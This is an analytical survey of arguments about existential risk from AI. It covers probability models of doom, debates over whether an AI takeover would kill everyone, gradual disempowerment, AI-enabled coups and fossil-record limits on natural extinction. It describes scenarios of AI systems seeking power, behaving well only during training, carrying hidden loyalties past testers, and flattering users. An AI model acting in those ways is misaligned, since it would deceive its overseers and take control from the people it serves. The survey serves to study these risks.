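The stories can support conflicting policies. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Someone who relies on oversight will want as many such devices as possible, while someone who hopes for a ban has to count the lost warning as a drawback. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accidents that do happen as an argument for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

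To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, of which only one has to hold. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. The chance of destruction is then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

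The paper works this out for five imaginary people.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau succeeds | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau succeeds | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment succeeds | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight succeeds | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

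Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to justify putting the chance of destruction below 5%. To get as low as 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would have to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of 75%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The paper also mistakenly states that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That factor applies to the chance of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, which differ by a factor of about three.

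These probabilities are conditional, as in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. The probability for alignment assumes that companies have already built extremely powerful systems and governments have failed to stop them, which may leave safety researchers little time. Anyone who gives alignment a 50% chance in general should therefore probably give it a lower chance under these conditions.

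The risk estimate also depends on the number of layers. If the moderate optimist added a fifth way to survive and gave it a 50% chance too, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that other survival stories are possible, but they don't calculate how adding one would change the estimate.

Their P(doom) covers more than extinction. It also includes near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their own lives.

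### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks the narrower question of whether misaligned, power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, can plan, but it is not strategically aware because it models only the game.

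He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The last column shows the running product.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
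| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total. He had never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled, but is no more pessimistic about alignment than Carlsmith was, would get 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%, from the other four.

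*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps these premises onto a slightly different set of claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This matters for the third and fourth premises because a system that could tell training from use might behave well only during training.

Cappelen and colleagues write about survival and Carlsmith about catastrophe, but in both calculations several things must all go wrong before humanity is lost, and every extra condition lowers the estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this may bias people towards estimates that are too low. Eli would instead ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares had a similar complaint about Carlsmith's report, and his own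 estimate was above 77%.

Estimates of the risk depend on whether humanity needs only one success or several. If any one of four successes would save humanity, and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. If humanity needs all four, its chance of survival is 6.25%. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which assumption is right, because that depends on whether a single success, such as a ban that lasted for centuries, would be enough.

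Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk he is estimating. He also has reasons to think his estimate may be too high. The argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. Nobody has yet seen AI systems disempower humanity, or come close, so the fifth premise in particular has no track record. Tests of current systems can provide some evidence about whether AI systems seek power, but much less about whether they would succeed in disempowering humanity.

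Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are probabilities of different outcomes over different periods. Carlsmith's period ends in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. Cappelen and colleagues would count a benign AI government that people could never remove as survival, whereas Carlsmith would count it as permanent disempowerment, and very probably as an existential catastrophe.

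### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeover would lead to it, for three main reasons. An AI system with ambitious goals would have other uses for the land, energy and matter that people depend on. Its factories and power plants could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. It would also have a reason to remove people because, even if they were too weak to defeat it themselves, they might build a rival superintelligence that could.

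In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that if AI systems had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably because of industrial growth so extreme that it boiled the oceans or took the planet apart. But he thinks even a very weak reason might be enough to save people. Keeping them alive would probably delay the growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that a system able to use the resources of a large part of the universe would be giving up well under a billionth of them. People might still lose the biosphere and end up in a shelter.

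A similar reply applies to the fear of rivals. Under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter grants that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI system to win a conflict, but argues that a very powerful one could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep people's chance of causing it serious trouble well below one in a billion. If so, the danger of deliberate killing is greatest from systems that are only just strong enough to take over. For stronger systems, even a slight preference about whether people live or die would outweigh the practical reasons for killing them.

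Greenblatt suggests two reasons an AI system might slightly prefer that humans survive. Training might leave it with some concern for them, or someone else might make it worthwhile to spare them. For example, the AI system might one day meet aliens who would offer it something in return for sparing humanity. It might also make an "acausal" trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they can predict that the other would do the same.

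AI systems that cared slightly about humans might still not save any of them. An impatient system might not accept even a month's delay to do so. Several systems in an industrial race might be unable to agree on a pause. A system might also never act on its slight concern, as human organisations often neglect their smallest priorities.

Assuming an AI takeover happens, Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance the AIs would have at least slight concern for humans, and a 20% chance that this concern would not be enough to prevent extinction. After several adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. AIs that actively wanted people dead add about 4%, and killing during the takeover adds about 5%, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore roughly half of humanity (0.25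 + 0.75 × 0.35). He describes the notes containing these estimates as "pretty low-effort".

A reader who liked the reasoning put the chance of slight concern at only 10–15%, and so reached a very different answer. They argued that training good enough to make an AI system care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. This is a serious problem for the optimistic view, because the systems that take over are the ones whose training went badly wrong. If slight concern is enough to save people four times out of five, lowering its probability from 85% to 12% reduces the share of takeovers in which it saves them from 68% to about 10%. Much of the disagreement over extinction therefore depends on this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

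Yudkowsky and Soares give another answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book. Even if an AI system did care, it might care about something slightly different from what people would choose. If it cared about people getting what they want, for example, it might grant every wish, using only a small amount of resources, until someone wished for the end of humanity. Or it might first separate people so that they couldn't kill one another, and most of them would then ruin their own minds or lives with careless wishes. Only the first of these futures ends in extinction, so the second is a better argument that a takeover would be terrible than that it would kill everyone.

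In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate guesses for several of the outcomes that people lump together as "doom".

| Outcome | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some way | 46% |

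The last three figures cover the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. The 46% combines the takeovers, the 9% for other deaths, and a further 15% for disasters such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano used "most people" to mean more than half, so his chance of extinction in the strict sense may be lower still. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". Even as rough estimates, they show that a P(doom) given without a definition of doom conveys little, since he could honestly have answered 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%.

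Christiano and Greenblatt both give substantial probability to takeovers that kill some people and spare others. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thinks such outcomes are unlikely. He argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and that either they would win or the AI system would exterminate them to end the threat. He also compares a takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives on as if in a zoo. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

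The plane crash is a poor model in one respect, because everyone on board is in the same place and hits the ground at the same speed, while humanity is spread over every continent. The argument about resistance is stronger, but it is most convincing for AI systems that people could seriously threaten. A system that could contain eight billion people with almost no effort would have little need to exterminate them.

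*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates the likelihood of AI takeover and of AI-caused extinction from sets of events that each might plausibly resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world is far higher than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and the result depends on which events he counts as similar. Still, it gives a reason to expect a gap between takeover and extinction that doesn't rely on guesses about what an AI system would want or how kind it would be.

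The estimated chance of extinction depends heavily on the size of that gap. Carlsmith's original figures imply a 5.4% chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. If a quarter of those cases ended in extinction, as Greenblatt's guess suggests, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 1.4%. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a takeover kills everyone, it would be close to 5.4%.

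### If machines replace humanity

An AI system that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation, which an asteroid could not do. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for such successors, and Ord notes in *The Precipice* that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create.

Carlsmith's sixth premise depends on how good the successors' civilisation would be, and he gives it 95% because he doubts that an accidental successor would build a good future. He argues against the hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share the same values. If programmers built a system to lose at chess, greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not make it see that it ought to win or to reduce poverty. He takes other grounds for hope more seriously, such as the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious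 and happy, or that training would have given them some human values.

He objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand the choice well enough to make it. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule over AI systems forever. He argues that some AI systems may deserve moral concern, and that sharing power with them may eventually be right.

Uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, makes it even harder to say who has survived. Cappelen and colleagues treat a future in which people upload themselves and merge with AI systems as a special case of survival. They also quote a remark by the American judge Richard Posner that suggests the opposite: people think of early hominids as extinct, not as having turned into us. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI system uploads them against their will, but not if they choose to be uploaded or would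 accept it on reflection. He also doesn't count it as extinction if people knowingly turn themselves into something very unlike humans.

| Outcome | Is it human extinction? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone and build a civilisation with no conscious minds | Yes | Yes |
| Machines kill everyone and build a flourishing civilisation | Yes | Perhaps not, if the machines' lives count |
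| Everyone freely chooses uploading | No, by Greenblatt's definition; yes, if only biological humans count | Not necessarily |
| People live on under AI rule and never regain a say | No | Very probably, in Carlsmith's view |

The definitions are hardest to accept in the second row, where a researcher who cares mainly about the long-term future could argue that little had been lost even though eight billion people had died.

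## Arguments that AI could ruin humanity's future without seizing power

A takeover requires AI systems that seek power and win it, but humanity could also lose its future without a takeover. Many smaller harms could weaken society until it collapses for good. Economies and governments that no longer need people could gradually stop serving them. Or a few people could use obedient AI systems to become rulers whom nobody can remove.

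### Many small harms and a final shock

Most accounts of existential risk from AI centre on one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence turning the planet into computing hardware. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many less severe harms, which make one another worse and weaken society's ability to recover, until eventually a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change has a similar structure, since individual emissions do little damage but together may change the climate irreversibly.

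Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, a little more skilfully each time. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

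Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

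The threshold in this story is the point at which society is so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, society can recover from any shock smaller than 100, and the cyberattack has a size of 40. If five harms each lower the limit by 10, it falls to 50 and society still recovers. If the harms also aggravate one another and lower the limit by another 20, it falls to 30, and the same attack causes permanent collapse.

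Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the real threshold lies. She writes that setting one would require risk assessment, historical precedents, expert judgement and regular updating, and she leaves the task to other work. Without an estimate, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a society that hasn't collapsed could be safe or very close to the threshold.

The general mechanism is familiar from engineering. Chin cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex, tightly connected system combine into a disaster, even though each part seems to work as intended. The cyberattack is a less convincing example. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but an attack on the grids of three continents would also be a disaster for a healthy one, so it is unclear how much of the collapse the earlier harms explain.

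### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that doesn't need a final shock. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

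In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies sell goods such as coffee to people who can pay for them, and most of those people earn their money by working. If AI did the work instead, much less of the national income would reach them, and companies would have less reason to produce what those people want.

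Competition would push companies to replace people with AI even if their managers disliked it. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and is subject to payroll taxes and employment law. The change could begin before AI is good enough to do the job. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills that profession requires, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI.

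Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and taxes on AI companies could put many other governments in the same position. Automated police and soldiers would also remove an old safeguard, because humans can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Ideas, too, have always needed people to keep them alive, so a movement that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless example. Users published their conversations with it, the conversations entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar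 behaviour in other companies' models.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread damage to one another as easily as they can correct it, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. Suppose most people lose their wages to automation, and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but the government now depends on the companies for its revenue, and the citizens depend on the government. The companies can use their influence to weaken the rules on automation and to pay for media that make further automation seem normal. More people then lose their jobs, and they have less power to object than before.

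Attempts to fix one system can put more strain on another. If the state regulates culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and believe. If voters get more direct control over the state, anyone who can manipulate voters also gains more control over it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and can no longer direct it. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could end in extinction without anyone having decided to kill people, as in the unintentional branch of Critch and Tsimerman's tree.

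The argument is strongest on incentives, which already push companies and states towards automation. It is weaker on how far those incentives would push them. Even oil states need people to run them, so there are only partial historical precedents for a state that could run without people.

### A dictatorship that needs no supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike. AI systems that could do all these jobs would end that dependence.

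A head of state might demand that military robots put the leader's orders above the law. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to one person, and those systems could build the same loyalty into the next generation of AI systems. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

The report illustrates this with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who takes charge of an American national AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He worries that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, so he follows an AI adviser's suggestion and orders his systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. The armed forces then deploy drones and tanks that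 run on the project's AI. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

Coups have succeeded without AI, some with only a few battalions. AI might make the resulting regime last much longer, leaving everyone alive but with no way to change the government. Strikes and protests would have little effect on a ruler with an AI workforce and an AI army. The ruler could also dismiss the people who had helped with the coup. The regime could outlast the ruler if the AI systems obeyed a chosen successor.

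A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and affected the whole world. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI. Extending that control to the rest of the world is less certain than the initial coup, since other countries would have nuclear weapons, their own AI systems and a strong reason to resist.

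### How the routes compare with a takeover

| | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow decline, then sudden collapse | Slow, perhaps with no clear turning point | Hidden preparation, then a sudden seizure | Often sudden, perhaps after a long deception |
| **Intent** | Some people intend particular harms, but nobody intends the collapse | Nobody needs to intend it | A person or small group wants power | AI systems seek power |
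| **Who holds power at the end** | Perhaps nobody | Institutions run by AI, or a few owners | The leaders of the coup | AI systems |
| **Warning signs** | Failures spread between sectors and take longer to repair | AI makes more of the decisions, and people can't follow or overrule them | Leaders replace staff with AI loyal to them, or hoard the best models | AI systems deceive people or resist correction |
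| **Main remedy** | Regulators in many sectors who share data | Limits on AI's influence and stronger means of human control | Audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to capable models | Better alignment, oversight and containment |

Gradual disempowerment may be the hardest to recognise, because its early stages could look like success, with rapid growth, less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, the number of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could reverse this.

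How individuals use AI may also provide warning signs. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), deferring to an AI system is not disempowering in itself. The paper predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If so, people who work without AI might lose influence first, while those who use it still feel more powerful than ever.

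The remedies can conflict. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe, and a network of separate monitors to guard against an accumulative one. But Reeves used a central project with exclusive access to the best models for his coup. Central control would be much safer if several independent bodies could inspect the project and none of them could command it alone.

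Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI's influence would mainly buy time. A country that kept people in charge at a high economic cost might fall behind one that didn't, so the limits would need international agreement. They also recommend faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they admit nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

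### Whether people could reverse a slow process

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues for working on other dangers first because a slow process gives people time to react. By the time a takeover or coup was obvious, it might be too late to act, and a powerful opponent would be resisting. If disempowerment were gradual, researchers could study the problem as it unfolded and would have better AI to help them. If literally everyone was losing power, everyone would have a reason to stop it.

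Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. The feedback in their scenarios always makes matters worse, but real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change. People organise against technologies they fear, and politicians can win votes by joining them. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch, and sometimes to reverse.

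This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. However, Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before such AI exists, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. Resistance might stop gradual disempowerment, or it might be the shock that triggers an accumulative collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could see they were losing control of governments, markets and media and still fail to act together, because they would have to act through those same institutions. Climate change shows that governments can do too little despite decades of clear warnings, though not that they could never do enough.

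A more specific answer concerns lost skills. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise by normal means. For example, a tax authority that had relied on AI for twenty years might employ nobody who could do the work. To go back, it would have to train thousands of people while they performed worse than the AI, and every year its managers would have a good reason to postpone the effort. The paper does not specify where the threshold lies for any real institution. It also warns that formal channels for complaints could make matters worse, because people who see their objections recorded may accept even more delegation.

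However, a determined society could take back decisions from AI even if a sensible manager would consider it too expensive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A tax authority that could retrain its staff in ten years at great expense would have lost its independence, but not permanently. To show that disempowerment was permanent, an argument would have to explain why every way of reversing it had become impossible, including the expensive ones. None of these arguments has yet done that in detail.

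### Whether well-aligned AI would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes that AI systems that did what their users wanted would presumably warn a president or chief executive who was about to lose control. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries, and they have selfish reasons to listen. They could also use AI to negotiate agreements with one another. It is hard to see why they would all compete so fiercely that they lost everything.

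The notes raise a similar objection about money. People who no longer earned wages could still own companies and land. If AI systems received no wages, all the income would go to human owners, and if AI systems did receive wages, governments could tax them. This would leave many people poor and a few extremely rich, but it wouldn't disempower everyone. The podcast host Rob Wiblin made much the same point to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thinks ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its owner.

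A simple model shows how people might lose control through competition. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and each week the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same but requires that its people stay in charge. This requirement rules out some of the best strategies, so Team A wins, and its people may no longer be in charge of anything.

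The result depends on how much of a disadvantage Team B's condition creates. The disadvantage would be large if people had to approve every decision. It might be almost zero if people let AI make the decisions but kept the profits and the right to dismiss it, as shareholders do with managers whose work they barely understand. Competition gives a company a reason to let AI run the business, but there is no obvious competitive reason to give up ownership as well.

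Ownership may not protect people for long, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite being rich when the industrial revolution began. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example is better evidence that power can shift between groups of people than that all humans can lose it.

Leaders might also get good advice and be unable to follow it. A chief executive who slows down automation may be replaced by someone who won't, and a prime minister has to satisfy a party and a civil service. On this view, powerful people already serve their institutions as much as they direct them, and AI loyal to an institution would give it more power over them. Critics reply that shareholders and board members want to keep their own power, and that this self-interest should keep at least some humans in control.

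Some people might not want the warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case that humanity could lose power gradually even if alignment is solved. Its scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. Most customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Those who insist on the truth tend to use less AI, start fewer companies and lose influence. People come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own worthless projects. No AI system ever tries to take over, but humanity's share of the world keeps shrinking. The paper describes this case as more convincing than expected, but its guess is still that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

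Handing over decisions might also be good for people. The same author compares human leaders in a world of wise and capable AI to a ten-year-old making important decisions, and thinks keeping them in charge could be a grave mistake. Someone who cares mainly about good outcomes may agree, but someone who thinks people should be able to choose their own future will want humans to keep a way to change their minds, however good the AI's decisions are.

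### Whether these are separate existential risks

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so an accumulation of social harms may not count as "existential". Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that today's world is far more connected. COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted the global economy, and a collapse could spread the same way.

In her reply, she explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. She concludes only that recovery in her scenario would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, so the scenario is a global catastrophe that might become an existential one. Its gradual start doesn't rule this out, even though Ord uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", because permanently losing humanity's future would be just as great a loss whether it took an afternoon or fifty years.

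*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that the slow routes aren't separate from the ones researchers already study. It argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of humans. A distinct risk would require AI systems that stay slightly misaligned for years, enough to neglect human interests but not enough to seize power. That state probably wouldn't last, it argues, because millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. Fairly well-aligned systems would probably solve the problem, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work and prepare a takeover.

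Some defenders of the gradual argument accept part of this, and value the argument partly because it shows how gradual disempowerment could make a takeover more likely. A society that had already given AI control of its factories, police and laws would be much easier to seize.

A human coup carried out with AI can also be hard to distinguish from an AI takeover. A leader who seized a country with an AI army would have to trust it, since few humans would be willing to help keep it under control. The AI systems might obey only as long as a human figurehead was useful to them. Outsiders would see a dictator giving orders, and might have no way to tell whether the AI systems would still obey an order they didn't like.

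## What it would take to kill everyone: the record, physical models and scenario studies

Humanity's long survival shows that natural dangers rarely kill everyone, and researchers can use fossils to estimate how rarely. For nuclear weapons, engineered germs and AI, they instead calculate how much damage a disaster could do and who would survive it, or try to construct a scenario that nobody survives.

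### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Suppose nature has the same chance *p* of wiping out humanity every year. Humanity's chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *p*, and its chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to work out how large *p* could be. They took the 200,000 years from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia.

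If *p* were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about 6 in 10 million. If *p* were 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore almost certain that the yearly risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 14,000, and they think it is probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits cover all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones, because early humans were exposed to those too.

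Longer records give tighter limits.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives about a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

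The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on what someone believed before looking at the fossils. A person who thought a risk of 1 in 87,000 and a negligible risk were equally likely would now give the higher one about 9%. A person who started out 90% sure of the higher risk would still give it 47%. The evidence against a risk of 1 in 14,000 is much stronger. Someone who started out 90% sure of that risk would now give it only about six chances in a million.

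One objection is that people can study their past only if their ancestors survived, so they will find a record of survival however dangerous the world was. To test how much this could bias the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that early humans needed a further step, such as language or writing, before they could investigate their own history. In the simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening every year, and the bias raises the looser limit by less than a factor of two and the strict one by about a fifth.

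The effect is small because, if extinction usually came quickly, the only species to develop science would be those that did so quickly. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and typically needs a million years to develop science. The few species that develop science before dying out will typically do so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a very short history rather than a long one like ours.

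This reply fails if science can't arrive early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species that could ask the question would have survived at least that long, so its survival would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million. (The paper says 1 in 200 million, but its formula gives 1 in 485 million.) Anyone who thinks humanity might have been that lucky should also accept that science could have come early by luck. Archaeology gives this view some support. Modern behaviour, such as symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago.

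Other species provide a check, because humans could be here to study them whether or not they had survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

Volcanoes come closest to contradicting the limit. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the strict limit would allow for extinction itself. But most of these eruptions evidently don't kill everyone. The most severe of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

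Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids directly, without relying on humanity's record of survival. They have worked out the paths of about 95% of those more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century. Some researchers think a few human populations would survive even the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres wide, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs.

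### Why the limit doesn't cover new technologies

The calculation assumes that the risk today is no higher than the risk early humans faced. That is reasonable for supernovas but not for nuclear weapons, which people have lived with for only 81 years. The same formula gives a 10% chance of surviving 81 years when the yearly risk is about 2.8% (0.972⁸¹ ≈ 0.1). The record therefore rules out a risk of nuclear extinction above 2.8% a year with the same modest confidence that it rules out a natural risk above 1 in 87,000 a year. The nuclear limit is more than 2,000 times higher, and at a risk just below it, humanity would probably go extinct within a few decades.

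The formula gives no limit for AI systems that could take over the world, because people have not lived with one for even a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this part of their argument is far more speculative. Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war somewhere between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, a one-in-three chance of war means a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times the strict limit for all natural causes combined. Kennedy's odds were a participant's impression and the one in a thousand is an assumption, so the example doesn't measure human-made risks, but it does show that they could exceed natural ones even if very few nuclear wars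 would kill everyone.

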